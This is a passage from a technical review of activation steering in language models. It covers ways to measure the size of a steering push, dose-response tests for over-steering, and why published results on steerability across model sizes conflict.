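| 10 | 1.156 | 0.896 | 0.495 | 0.896 |

The relative perturbation necessarily grows in proportion to the strength. The cosine follows almost exactly from the relative perturbation, so it adds very little information. It also makes the perturbation look smaller than it is. At strength 10, the cosine is still 0.90 even though the perturbation is half as long as the activation.

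These numbers don't show whether a relative perturbation of 0.25 is large, because that depends on how much normal activations vary. Suppose every activation has a common part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1. The activations for two unrelated prompts then have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A relative perturbation of 0.25 adds a vector two and a half times as long as the individual part, and the steered activation has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. It is therefore less similar to the original than the activations for unrelated prompts are to each other.

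The typical distance between normal activations is a better reference for judging a steering vector's size than the length of those activations. Relative to that distance, the function vectors that Shih and colleagues used were very large.

### Distance scaled by normal variation

The covariance-scaled distance, or Mahalanobis distance, measures movement in each direction relative to the spread of normal activations in that direction. A push of length 1 counts as 0.1 units along an axis with a standard deviation of 10, but as 10 units if the standard deviation is 0.1. On average, a push αv raises the squared distance by α² vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

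For a difference in means, this increase has an upper limit. Take the contrastive inputs themselves as the normal activations, half of them positive and half negative. The gap between the two classes is then part of the normal variation. If Σ₀ is the covariance within each class,

Σ = Σ₀ + vvᵀ/4, and so vᵀΣ⁻¹v = s / (1 + s/4) < 4, with s = vᵀΣ₀⁻¹v.

At α = 1, the added vector is therefore always shorter than two units. Braun's vectors were also much shorter than a typical single activation difference, so over-steering at that strength is unlikely to explain his anti-steerable inputs. This argument is weaker if the researcher adds the vector at token positions where activations normally vary less than at the position used to compute it.

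A total distance over thousands of dimensions is also insensitive to a large shift along one of them. If activations have 4,096 entries and Gaussian variation, a normal activation has a squared distance of about 4,096, give or take 90. A push of ten standard deviations along a single axis adds only about 100. Researchers should therefore compare each steered activation with its own unsteered value, or measure the displacement along v alone. They also need many more activations than entries to estimate Σ. With only twice as many activations as entries, the estimated inverse of Σ is about twice as large as it should be.

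The covariance also describes only the overall spread of the activations. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, the centre of the circle is at distance zero from the mean, although no day lies there.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared natural activations with synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. They measured how much each activation's length grew as it passed through one or more layers. Natural activations usually grew a little, whereas synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer for each model, growth alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Later layers can therefore process an activation abnormally even when its covariance-scaled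 distance is normal.

### Sensitivity to small perturbations

Finlayson and colleagues moved activations along circles around the origin, which changes their direction but not their length, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. The output changed slowly around natural activations and fastest about 90 degrees away. They call the slow regions *basins*. Within a basin, small errors shrink relative to errors in the surrounding space, so the model tolerates some displacement.

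The path between two natural activations usually crosses a barrier where the output changes quickly, which is usually absent between two covariance-matched synthetic activations. The height of this barrier separated natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. Sensitivity at a single point does not distinguish the two kinds, because the output changes slowly near both, so low sensitivity at the steered activation h′ is compatible with h′ being abnormal. A researcher should therefore measure sensitivity along the whole path from h to h′.

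Leaving the normal range can also be harmless. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth gradually approached that of natural ones, which suggests that later layers correct part of the abnormality. A shift outside the range is also harmless if it lies along directions that don't affect any later layer.

Leaving the normal range is harmful when it activates something that ordinary text leaves inactive. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, x − 5), and x never exceeds 3 on ordinary text. Pushing x from 2 to 4 leaves the normal range without changing the unit's output, but pushing it from 2 to 7 switches on a computation that the model never performs on ordinary text. The unit's gradient at the unsteered activation is zero in both cases, so a local test would miss the problem. The new computation might also change a behaviour that the researcher isn't measuring. Researchers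 have to examine the outputs as well as the distance from normal activations, because no measure of distance can determine whether a push activates a new computation.

### Scoring the outputs along the path

Naturalness energy, which Wurgaft and colleagues introduced, examines the outputs. It starts from the Bhattacharyya distance between two probability distributions p and q,

−ln Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero if they are identical. For example, an even split between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from a certain Monday. The energy of a steering path is the average distance from its outputs to the nearest point on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs.

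In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) used this score to evaluate a method that learns its steering paths from the distances between outputs. On days, months, letters and ages, the target answer's final probability was 1.4 to 5.7 times as high as with the better baseline. The method's energy was better than the baselines' by a factor of 12 on days and 2.4 on months but worse on letters and ages, so a higher probability of the target did not always come with more natural outputs along the path.

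A steering vector that has no effect gets a nearly perfect energy score because the outputs don't change, so the score needs to be paired with a measure of the steering effect. The score also can't detect abnormal activations that produce normal outputs, and it depends on the curve used to represent normal outputs.

### The dose-response test

To test whether steering fails because it is too strong, a researcher can steer each prompt at many strengths, starting with very small ones, and record the logit difference. At each strength, they should also measure the damage to the model's general abilities, for example by checking how much worse it predicts unrelated text.

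| Effect at small strengths | Effect at larger strengths | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right sign | Collapses or reverses | Over-steering |
| Right sign but weak | Keeps growing | Strength too low, or a vector that points only partly in a useful direction |
| Wrong sign | Any | Estimation error, contextual readout or nonlinear encoding |
| None | None | Estimation error, contextual readout or nonlinear encoding |
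| None | Right sign above some threshold | The later layers correct small pushes |

The basins make it plausible that some vectors take effect only above a threshold strength. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese and found that the output switched language as the activation crossed from one basin to the next. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they steered only the first token of the response to a harmless question. When they pushed its activation far enough in the refusal direction to reach a second basin, the model refused. A researcher who tried only small strengths could wrongly conclude that such a vector has no effect. A reversed effect at small strengths is much stronger evidence than a missing one that the failure has a cause other than over-steering.

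The test has to use single prompts and enough small strengths, because steerability as Tan and colleagues measure it can hide over-steering. Suppose the effect on one prompt is α − 0.6α³. The effect has the right sign at every positive strength up to 1.29, but a line fitted to their seven strengths has a slope of −0.05 because the largest strengths dominate the fit. The prompt would count as having negative steerability even though the direction is right. Plotting the full curve for each prompt would reveal this.

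Even a clear case of over-steering may result from a poor estimate of the steering direction. A vector with a cosine of only 0.3 to the best direction must be more than three times as long as the best vector to have the same effect, so it can reach a damaging length before it achieves the intended effect. Researchers can test for this by optimising a constant vector. If the optimised vector achieves the intended effect at a length that causes no damage, the original vector had to be too long because of estimation error.

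Random directions of the same length as the steering vector control for the size of the push. If they damage the model as much as the steering vector does, size alone can explain the damage. Askari and colleagues ran this control at strength 5. The random pushes had the same relative perturbation as the probe directions, 0.25, but left the network's preference between the two routes unchanged, so size alone doesn't explain the effect of the probe directions. The control doesn't establish that the probe directions kept the activations normal, because a push can leave the normal range in a direction to which the network responds strongly.

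By contrast, Shih and colleagues used much longer function vectors. In Llama, steering with a random vector of the same length did worse than not steering, so displacement alone did harm.

However, a random vector of the same length as the steering vector can have a much greater covariance-scaled length. This is because normal activations vary a lot along some axes and very little along most others, and a random direction lies mostly along the latter. The shuffled difference in means that Yang and colleagues used, rescaled to the length of v, is a useful second control because it follows the normal variation. Researchers should use several control vectors and look at the size of their effects, ignoring their signs, because the signs will be arbitrary and the average effect could be close to zero.

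### What the measured curves show

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven language models and measured the damage as the increase in cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss, on a million tokens of web text. The loss was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at very large strengths. Their theory predicts that the increase near zero is proportional to the square of the steering strength α, whereas the intended effect is proportional to α. Halving a small strength should therefore halve the intended effect and reduce the damage to a quarter.

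They also had a language model judge whether the responses expressed the concept. The share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. Some curves deviated because at certain strengths the most likely next token was a punctuation mark and the text degenerated. To choose a strength, they suggest first finding the largest one before the output collapses, then taking the strength below it at which the responses express the concept most while the rise in loss stays under a set limit.

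One sign of collapse is that the output no longer depends on the prompt. Models rescale each activation to a standard length before the output matrix, so adding a large enough steering vector leaves almost nothing of the original activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength α grows, the logits approach the output matrix times the normalised steering vector, whatever the prompt was. On two-choice questions answered by letter, the model would then rank the same letter higher every time. If each letter is correct equally often, that letter is wrong on half of the questions, so extreme steering can produce two clusters of effects with opposite signs. Comparing the outputs for different prompts at the same strength would reveal this collapse.

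In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote two answers to each question, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. *Preference* is the log-probability of the first answer minus that of the second, which extends the logit difference to whole responses. *Utility* is the log-odds that the model gives either answer. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose roughly linearly at small steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility was usually highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute these curves to steering moving activations off the manifold where they normally lie.

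Their model multiplies a straight line by a *validity decay*, which represents how well the later layers can still process the activation:

preference = (aα + b) D(α) + c, with D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p).

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steering path meets the manifold, and L and p determine how quickly validity falls as the strength moves away from α₀. Utility follows D(α) without the rising term aα. With difference-in-means vectors, the fitted curves explained 95% to 99% of the variance in preference and 97% to 99% of the variance in utility.

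This close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation. The preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, since α₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths. Xu and colleagues also infer the decay from the outputs rather than measuring how far the activations are from normal ones.

Moreover, the final normalisation can produce the same formula without any manifold. Suppose we steer just before it, with a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to h. Let w be the difference between the output rows of the two answers, and k a constant. The logit difference is then

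m(α) = k w · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ = (k/‖h‖) (w · h + α w · v) (1 + α²/‖h‖²)^(−1/2).

This is the preference formula with α₀ = 0, L = ‖h‖² and p = ½. If v is not perpendicular to h, only α₀ and L change. The curve is nearly straight while the push is much shorter than the activation. When the two are equally long and w · h is zero, the curve has reached 71% of its final height. It then levels off because normalisation fixes the total length. The prompt's own contribution, w · h, shrinks by the same factor D.

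Xu and colleagues steered in the middle layers, so the later layers complicate this picture, but a curve that bends and levels off is not by itself evidence of an abnormal activation. Comparing the fitted p with ½, and L with the squared length of the activations in units of the steering vector, would show how much of the decay could be due to normalisation. Measuring the covariance-scaled distance or the barriers at the same strengths would test the manifold explanation directly.

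The utility measure wrongly counts a fluent answer in different words as a loss. Utility sometimes rose slightly under weak steering, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold. This rise is compatible with the U-shaped loss that Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict, because they predict the average loss over all training contexts, and steering can improve a single task while making that average worse.

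### Choosing the strength for each input

If some inputs can be steered further than others before steering fails, choosing the strength separately for each one should reduce failures. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B towards Chinese with the difference between its average activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia text. For each token, they searched along the steering direction for another basin and moved the activation to the point of lowest sensitivity there. If they found a basin only in the opposite direction, they didn't steer, because the output was then usually Chinese already. They compared this method with a fixed strength and with the best strength for each token, chosen in hindsight. The table gives the percentage of most likely next tokens in each script. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

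| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2 | 59.2 | 18.7 | 58.6 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2 | 68.1 | 8.2 | 74.8 |
| Per token, from the basins | 10.6 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 77.9 |
| Per token, best in hindsight | 4.4 | 79.1 | 3.9 | 82.4 |

Most of the improvement came from tuning a single strength. The basins lowered the share of non-Chinese tokens by a further 0.6 percentage points on Wikipedia and 1.6 points on other web text. These gains are statistically significant but small compared with the gain possible if the best strength were chosen in hindsight.

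That hindsight comparison can help diagnose other steering failures. Giving every token its best strength removed about three-quarters of the non-Chinese outputs seen at the untuned strength, so the choice of strength caused most of the failures. The rest, about 4% of all tokens, were mainly unfinished words that the model completed in English at any strength. For behaviours with anti-steerable examples, the comparison should allow only positive strengths, because a negative strength would also correct a reversed readout.

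The gain from the basins does not show that the fixed strength had pushed activations too far, because the method also corrects pushes that are too weak. The scoring misses some of the damage from over-steering. It checks only the next token's script, so a Chinese character that makes no sense in the sentence counts as a success.

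## Comparing steering across model sizes

A researcher can run all of these tests on a single model. A trend in steerability across model sizes would be hard to attribute to any one of the three causes, because each could become more or less severe as models grow. Published comparisons also disagree about which way the trend goes.

### What could change as models grow

A larger model usually has more entries in each activation, but it does not necessarily need more pairs for a stable average, because the sample-size formula depends on directional agreement c, not on the number of entries. If a model doubles in width and the new entries behave like the old ones, the squared length of μ and the variance σ² both double, so c stays the same. If the new entries add only unrelated variation, σ² doubles but the length of μ stays the same. An agreement of 0.3 then falls to 0.22, and the number of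 pairs needed for a cosine of 0.95 with the limit rises from 94 to 187. If the larger model separates the concept more clearly, c rises and fewer pairs are enough. In Hao and colleagues' measurements, the curves levelled off at similar sample sizes for Llama 3 8B and 70B, although the larger model's activations are twice as wide.

The readout could also become more or less dependent on context. A larger model has more layers and attention heads after the steered layer, so it has more ways to make a direction's effect depend on the rest of the prompt. But it may also have learned more general features that the later layers use in the same way across prompts. The average effect would not show which had happened. For example, steering might change the logit difference by +1 on 80% of prompts and −1 on the rest in a small model, and by +2 on 70% and −2 on the rest in a large one. The average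 effect is then higher in the large model (0.8 instead of 0.6), even though steering reverses on 30% of prompts instead of 20%.

A wider activation has room for more separate directions, so a larger model could encode a concept along a straight line where a smaller model uses a curve. This would make steering with a constant vector more effective. But a larger model could also use separate directions for finer distinctions, such as between refusing a dangerous request and declining a question it cannot answer, which would make a constant vector less effective.

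### Conflicting results

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on questions about refusal. Contrastive activation addition became less effective as the models grew. At every size, negative steering had a larger effect than positive steering, possibly because the models already refused often, which left little room for an increase. If the larger models refused more often before steering, this would also contribute to the decline with size.

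A smaller model also did better in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* by Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026). They steered OLMo-2 7B and 32B towards unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated and sycophantic responses, using four ways to compute the vector and ten strengths. Their utility score is the harmonic mean of how strongly the responses show the behaviour, how coherent they are and how varied their vocabulary is. Utility was lower in the 32B model in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method. The 7B model was significantly better in eight combinations and the 32B model in two. Less coherent or less varied responses could lower utility without a weaker steering effect, but the score for the behaviour alone was also lower on average in the 32B model. Two checkpoints are too few to establish a trend with size, and Deshpande and colleagues limit their claim to OLMo.

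Billa reports the opposite trend in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean rise in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The first row counts the concepts whose linear accessibility exceeds 10% at some layer, which involves no steering, and this count levels off from 2.8B. The second row measures steering, and its threefold increase happens entirely between the two smallest models. The 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has 16. If the figures use the best layer for each concept, as in Billa's other comparisons, a deeper model has more chances of a high value.

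The count could also rise because larger models answer more prompts correctly. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found the right answer on 47% to 95% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, depending on the type of question, but on at most 17% of those the model got wrong. A larger Pythia model that answers more prompts correctly would therefore have higher accessibility, even if it encoded and read each concept in the same way as a smaller one.

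Variation between models makes it hard to establish a trend with model size. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied function vectors, the related task vectors, and DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers. The results varied widely, and many models did not improve or got worse. None of these methods is a difference in means, so the results may not apply to ordinary steering vectors. But with this much variation, a few checkpoints from different families can easily show a trend by chance.

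### How a measurement can create a trend

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited steering towards concepts such as Paris in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. On five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, they first steered with an unscaled difference-in-means vector at a fixed strength and layer, and measured the probability of the target word's first token. The effect rose steadily with model size.

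They then changed three things. They set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested on others, and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the target words relative to control words, such as those for Tokyo. The average effects, from the smallest model to the largest, were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The effect rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of model size, but this trend was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

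This interval understates the uncertainty about the effect of model size. Wu and colleagues resampled the 24 concepts but kept the same five models, so the interval does not allow for the chance that another model of the same size would respond differently. A line fitted to the five averages, with each model as one observation, has about the same slope but an interval from roughly −3.7 to 4.3, so the five models are compatible with a large trend in either direction. In their own repeat with three test prompts per concept instead of six, the interval was −2.87 to 4.05. This is about eight times as wide as the original interval, but halving the number of prompts should widen it by a factor of 1.4 at most, so the original interval looks doubtful.

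Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the original trend. Their breakdown uses log-probabilities for all four combinations of strength and layer selection, so it supports this conclusion only for the outcome measure. With unscaled strengths and a fixed layer, the slope was 0.22 (interval −0.02 to 0.62), which is close to significant.

The outcome measure matters because the same change in logits raises a probability less when that probability starts near zero. If a larger model is more confident in its original answer, the target starts from a lower probability, and steering looks weaker even if it changes the logits by the same amount. Billa's mean effects are changes in probability, so they also depend on the starting probability.

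### Layers, search grids and precision

The best layer also shifts between models, even as a fraction of depth. Hao and colleagues found that layer 15 of 32 worked best in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model, which is 47% and 36% of the way through. In the audit, Wu and colleagues counted a concept as passing if the target's vector favoured the target, the control's vector favoured the control, and random vectors favoured neither. At a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through, with an added vector as long as the activation, the pass rates in the five Qwen3 models were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. When the layer and strength were chosen on other concepts, the rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and the chosen layer was about 80% of the way through every model. From the fixed-layer results alone, a researcher could have concluded that steering collapses in larger models.

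Steering also had a significant effect in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In most families, though, the effect was smaller than in the next smaller model tested:

| Family | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 14B | 13.1 | 32B | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11.0 | 70B | 4.5 |
| Mistral | 8B | 7.0 | 24B | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 21.0 | 27B | 22.9 |

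Wu and colleagues do not interpret these differences as a trend, because they searched only six combinations of layer and strength in the large models, compared with 15 in the Qwen3 models up to 14B. The smaller grid included the layer that worked best in those Qwen3 models but omitted the weakest and strongest steering strengths. Rescoring the small models at that layer, using only the three strengths common to both grids, would show how much of the drop comes from the coarser search.

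Reduced precision is a less likely explanation. The large models ran with their weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits to save memory. In Qwen3 32B, the effect was similar with 16-bit and 8-bit weights (4.9 and 4.3, with overlapping intervals). This comparison did not include 4-bit weights.

### Relative steering strength

In the Qwen3 models, the unscaled steering vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size. The same coefficient therefore pushed some models more than twice as hard as others, relative to their activations.

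Some of the conflicting results could arise because the same steering strength affects models of different sizes by different amounts. Hao and colleagues found that the effect of steering peaked at about the same height in Llama 3 8B and 70B, but the 70B model's curve was stretched over a wider range of strengths. Steering increased the target behaviour at strengths up to 2 in the 8B model and up to 6 in the 70B model. If the larger model needs three times the strength for the same effect, it will look only a third as steerable at any small fixed strength, even though both models can reach the same peak. This could also explain the decline that Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2.

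The stretched curve makes the side effects harder to interpret. The 70B model's larger loss on MMLU occurred at strength 2, which should be relatively mild for it. Yet the coherence of its free-form answers declined more slowly as the strength rose, so Hao and colleagues concluded that steering damages larger models less. Llama 3 70B itself graded coherence, so the scores may be biased towards the larger model's text.

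Deshpande and colleagues steered both OLMo models at every layer, using the same strengths, from 0.1 to 1.0. The 32B model has 64 layers and the 7B model has 32, so they steered the larger model at twice as many layers. The effects seem to add up across layers, since steering the 7B model towards unfaithfulness at only one layer worked best at a strength of 9.0, compared with 0.7 at all layers. The same range of strengths could therefore be too high for one model and about right for the other.

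Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a version of the relative perturbation that helps with this problem. At each layer, let m be the average length of the steering vectors for all behaviours and r the average length of unsteered activations. Raj rescales every vector to length m and defines the relative strength as

η = |α| m / r.

Suppose m is 2 and r is 20 in a small model, while m is 3 and r is 60 in a large one. A coefficient of 2 then gives η = 0.2 in the small model but only 0.1 in the large one. A coefficient of 4 would give the large model the same relative push as the small one.

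Raj tested seven behaviours in four models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the study provides a method for comparing sizes but no evidence about the effect of size. Relative strength predicted side effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in prediction loss on Wikipedia text across 56 interventions. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Model families can differ even at the same size, so mixing them in a comparison could make these differences look like effects of size.

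Equal relative strength doesn't guarantee equal influence on the output. Raj also steered one behaviour and measured the others, with η fixed at 0.20. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the depth, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested.

Another option is to match the models by side effects. Raj adjusted random vectors until they shifted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did, matching the shift to within 10% in about 95% of attempts. A researcher could use the same procedure to choose steering strengths that disrupt a small and a large model equally. This would compare how much steering achieves in each model for the same disruption, which may matter more in practice than its effect per unit of strength.

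### A more informative comparison

To find out why steerability changes with size, a researcher needs to repeat the tests for each cause at every size. The models should come from one family and share their training data as far as possible. The Pythia models are a good choice because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. The Qwen3 models come from separate training runs and may differ in more than size.

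1. Use the same contrastive pairs and test questions for all models, and leave out factual questions that some of the models cannot answer.
2. Choose the layer for each model on separate questions, from the same fine grid of relative depths.
3. Steer at the same relative strengths, starting with very small ones, and record the change in the logit difference on every prompt.
4. Split the pairs into halves and measure the similarity between the two resulting vectors.
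5. Train an optimised constant vector of the same length and measure its gain over the difference in means on new prompts.
6. Fit a nonlinear method to the activations alone, rescale its pushes to that length, and measure its gain over the optimised vector.

Suppose steerability improves with size. The other measurements would then suggest a reason:

| What else changes as models grow | Likely reason for the improvement |
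|---|---|
| The two halves agree more, and the optimised vector's gain shrinks | Less sampling noise |
| The halves agree equally well at every size, but the optimised vector's gain shrinks | Less bias |
| The optimised vector reverses fewer prompts, while activation differences are equally well aligned across contexts at every size | A more consistent readout |
| Activation differences align better across contexts, and the nonlinear method's gain shrinks | A straighter encoding |
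| None of these | A stronger response to the same relative push in the later layers |

Several of these changes could happen together, and comparing a few model sizes cannot separate them. The Qwen3 results varied so much that a trend across five models would have to be about 4 points per doubling in size to be statistically significant. From 0.6B to 14B, that adds up to 18 points, more than the average effect of 12.

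Comparing behaviours within the same models would help, because a checkpoint quirk that affects all behaviours equally would cancel out. If sampling noise caused the trend, the behaviours whose vectors become more stable in the larger model should largely be those whose steerability improves most, and a researcher could test this with 36 behaviours. The gains from the optimised vector and the nonlinear method allow similar tests for bias and nonlinear encoding.
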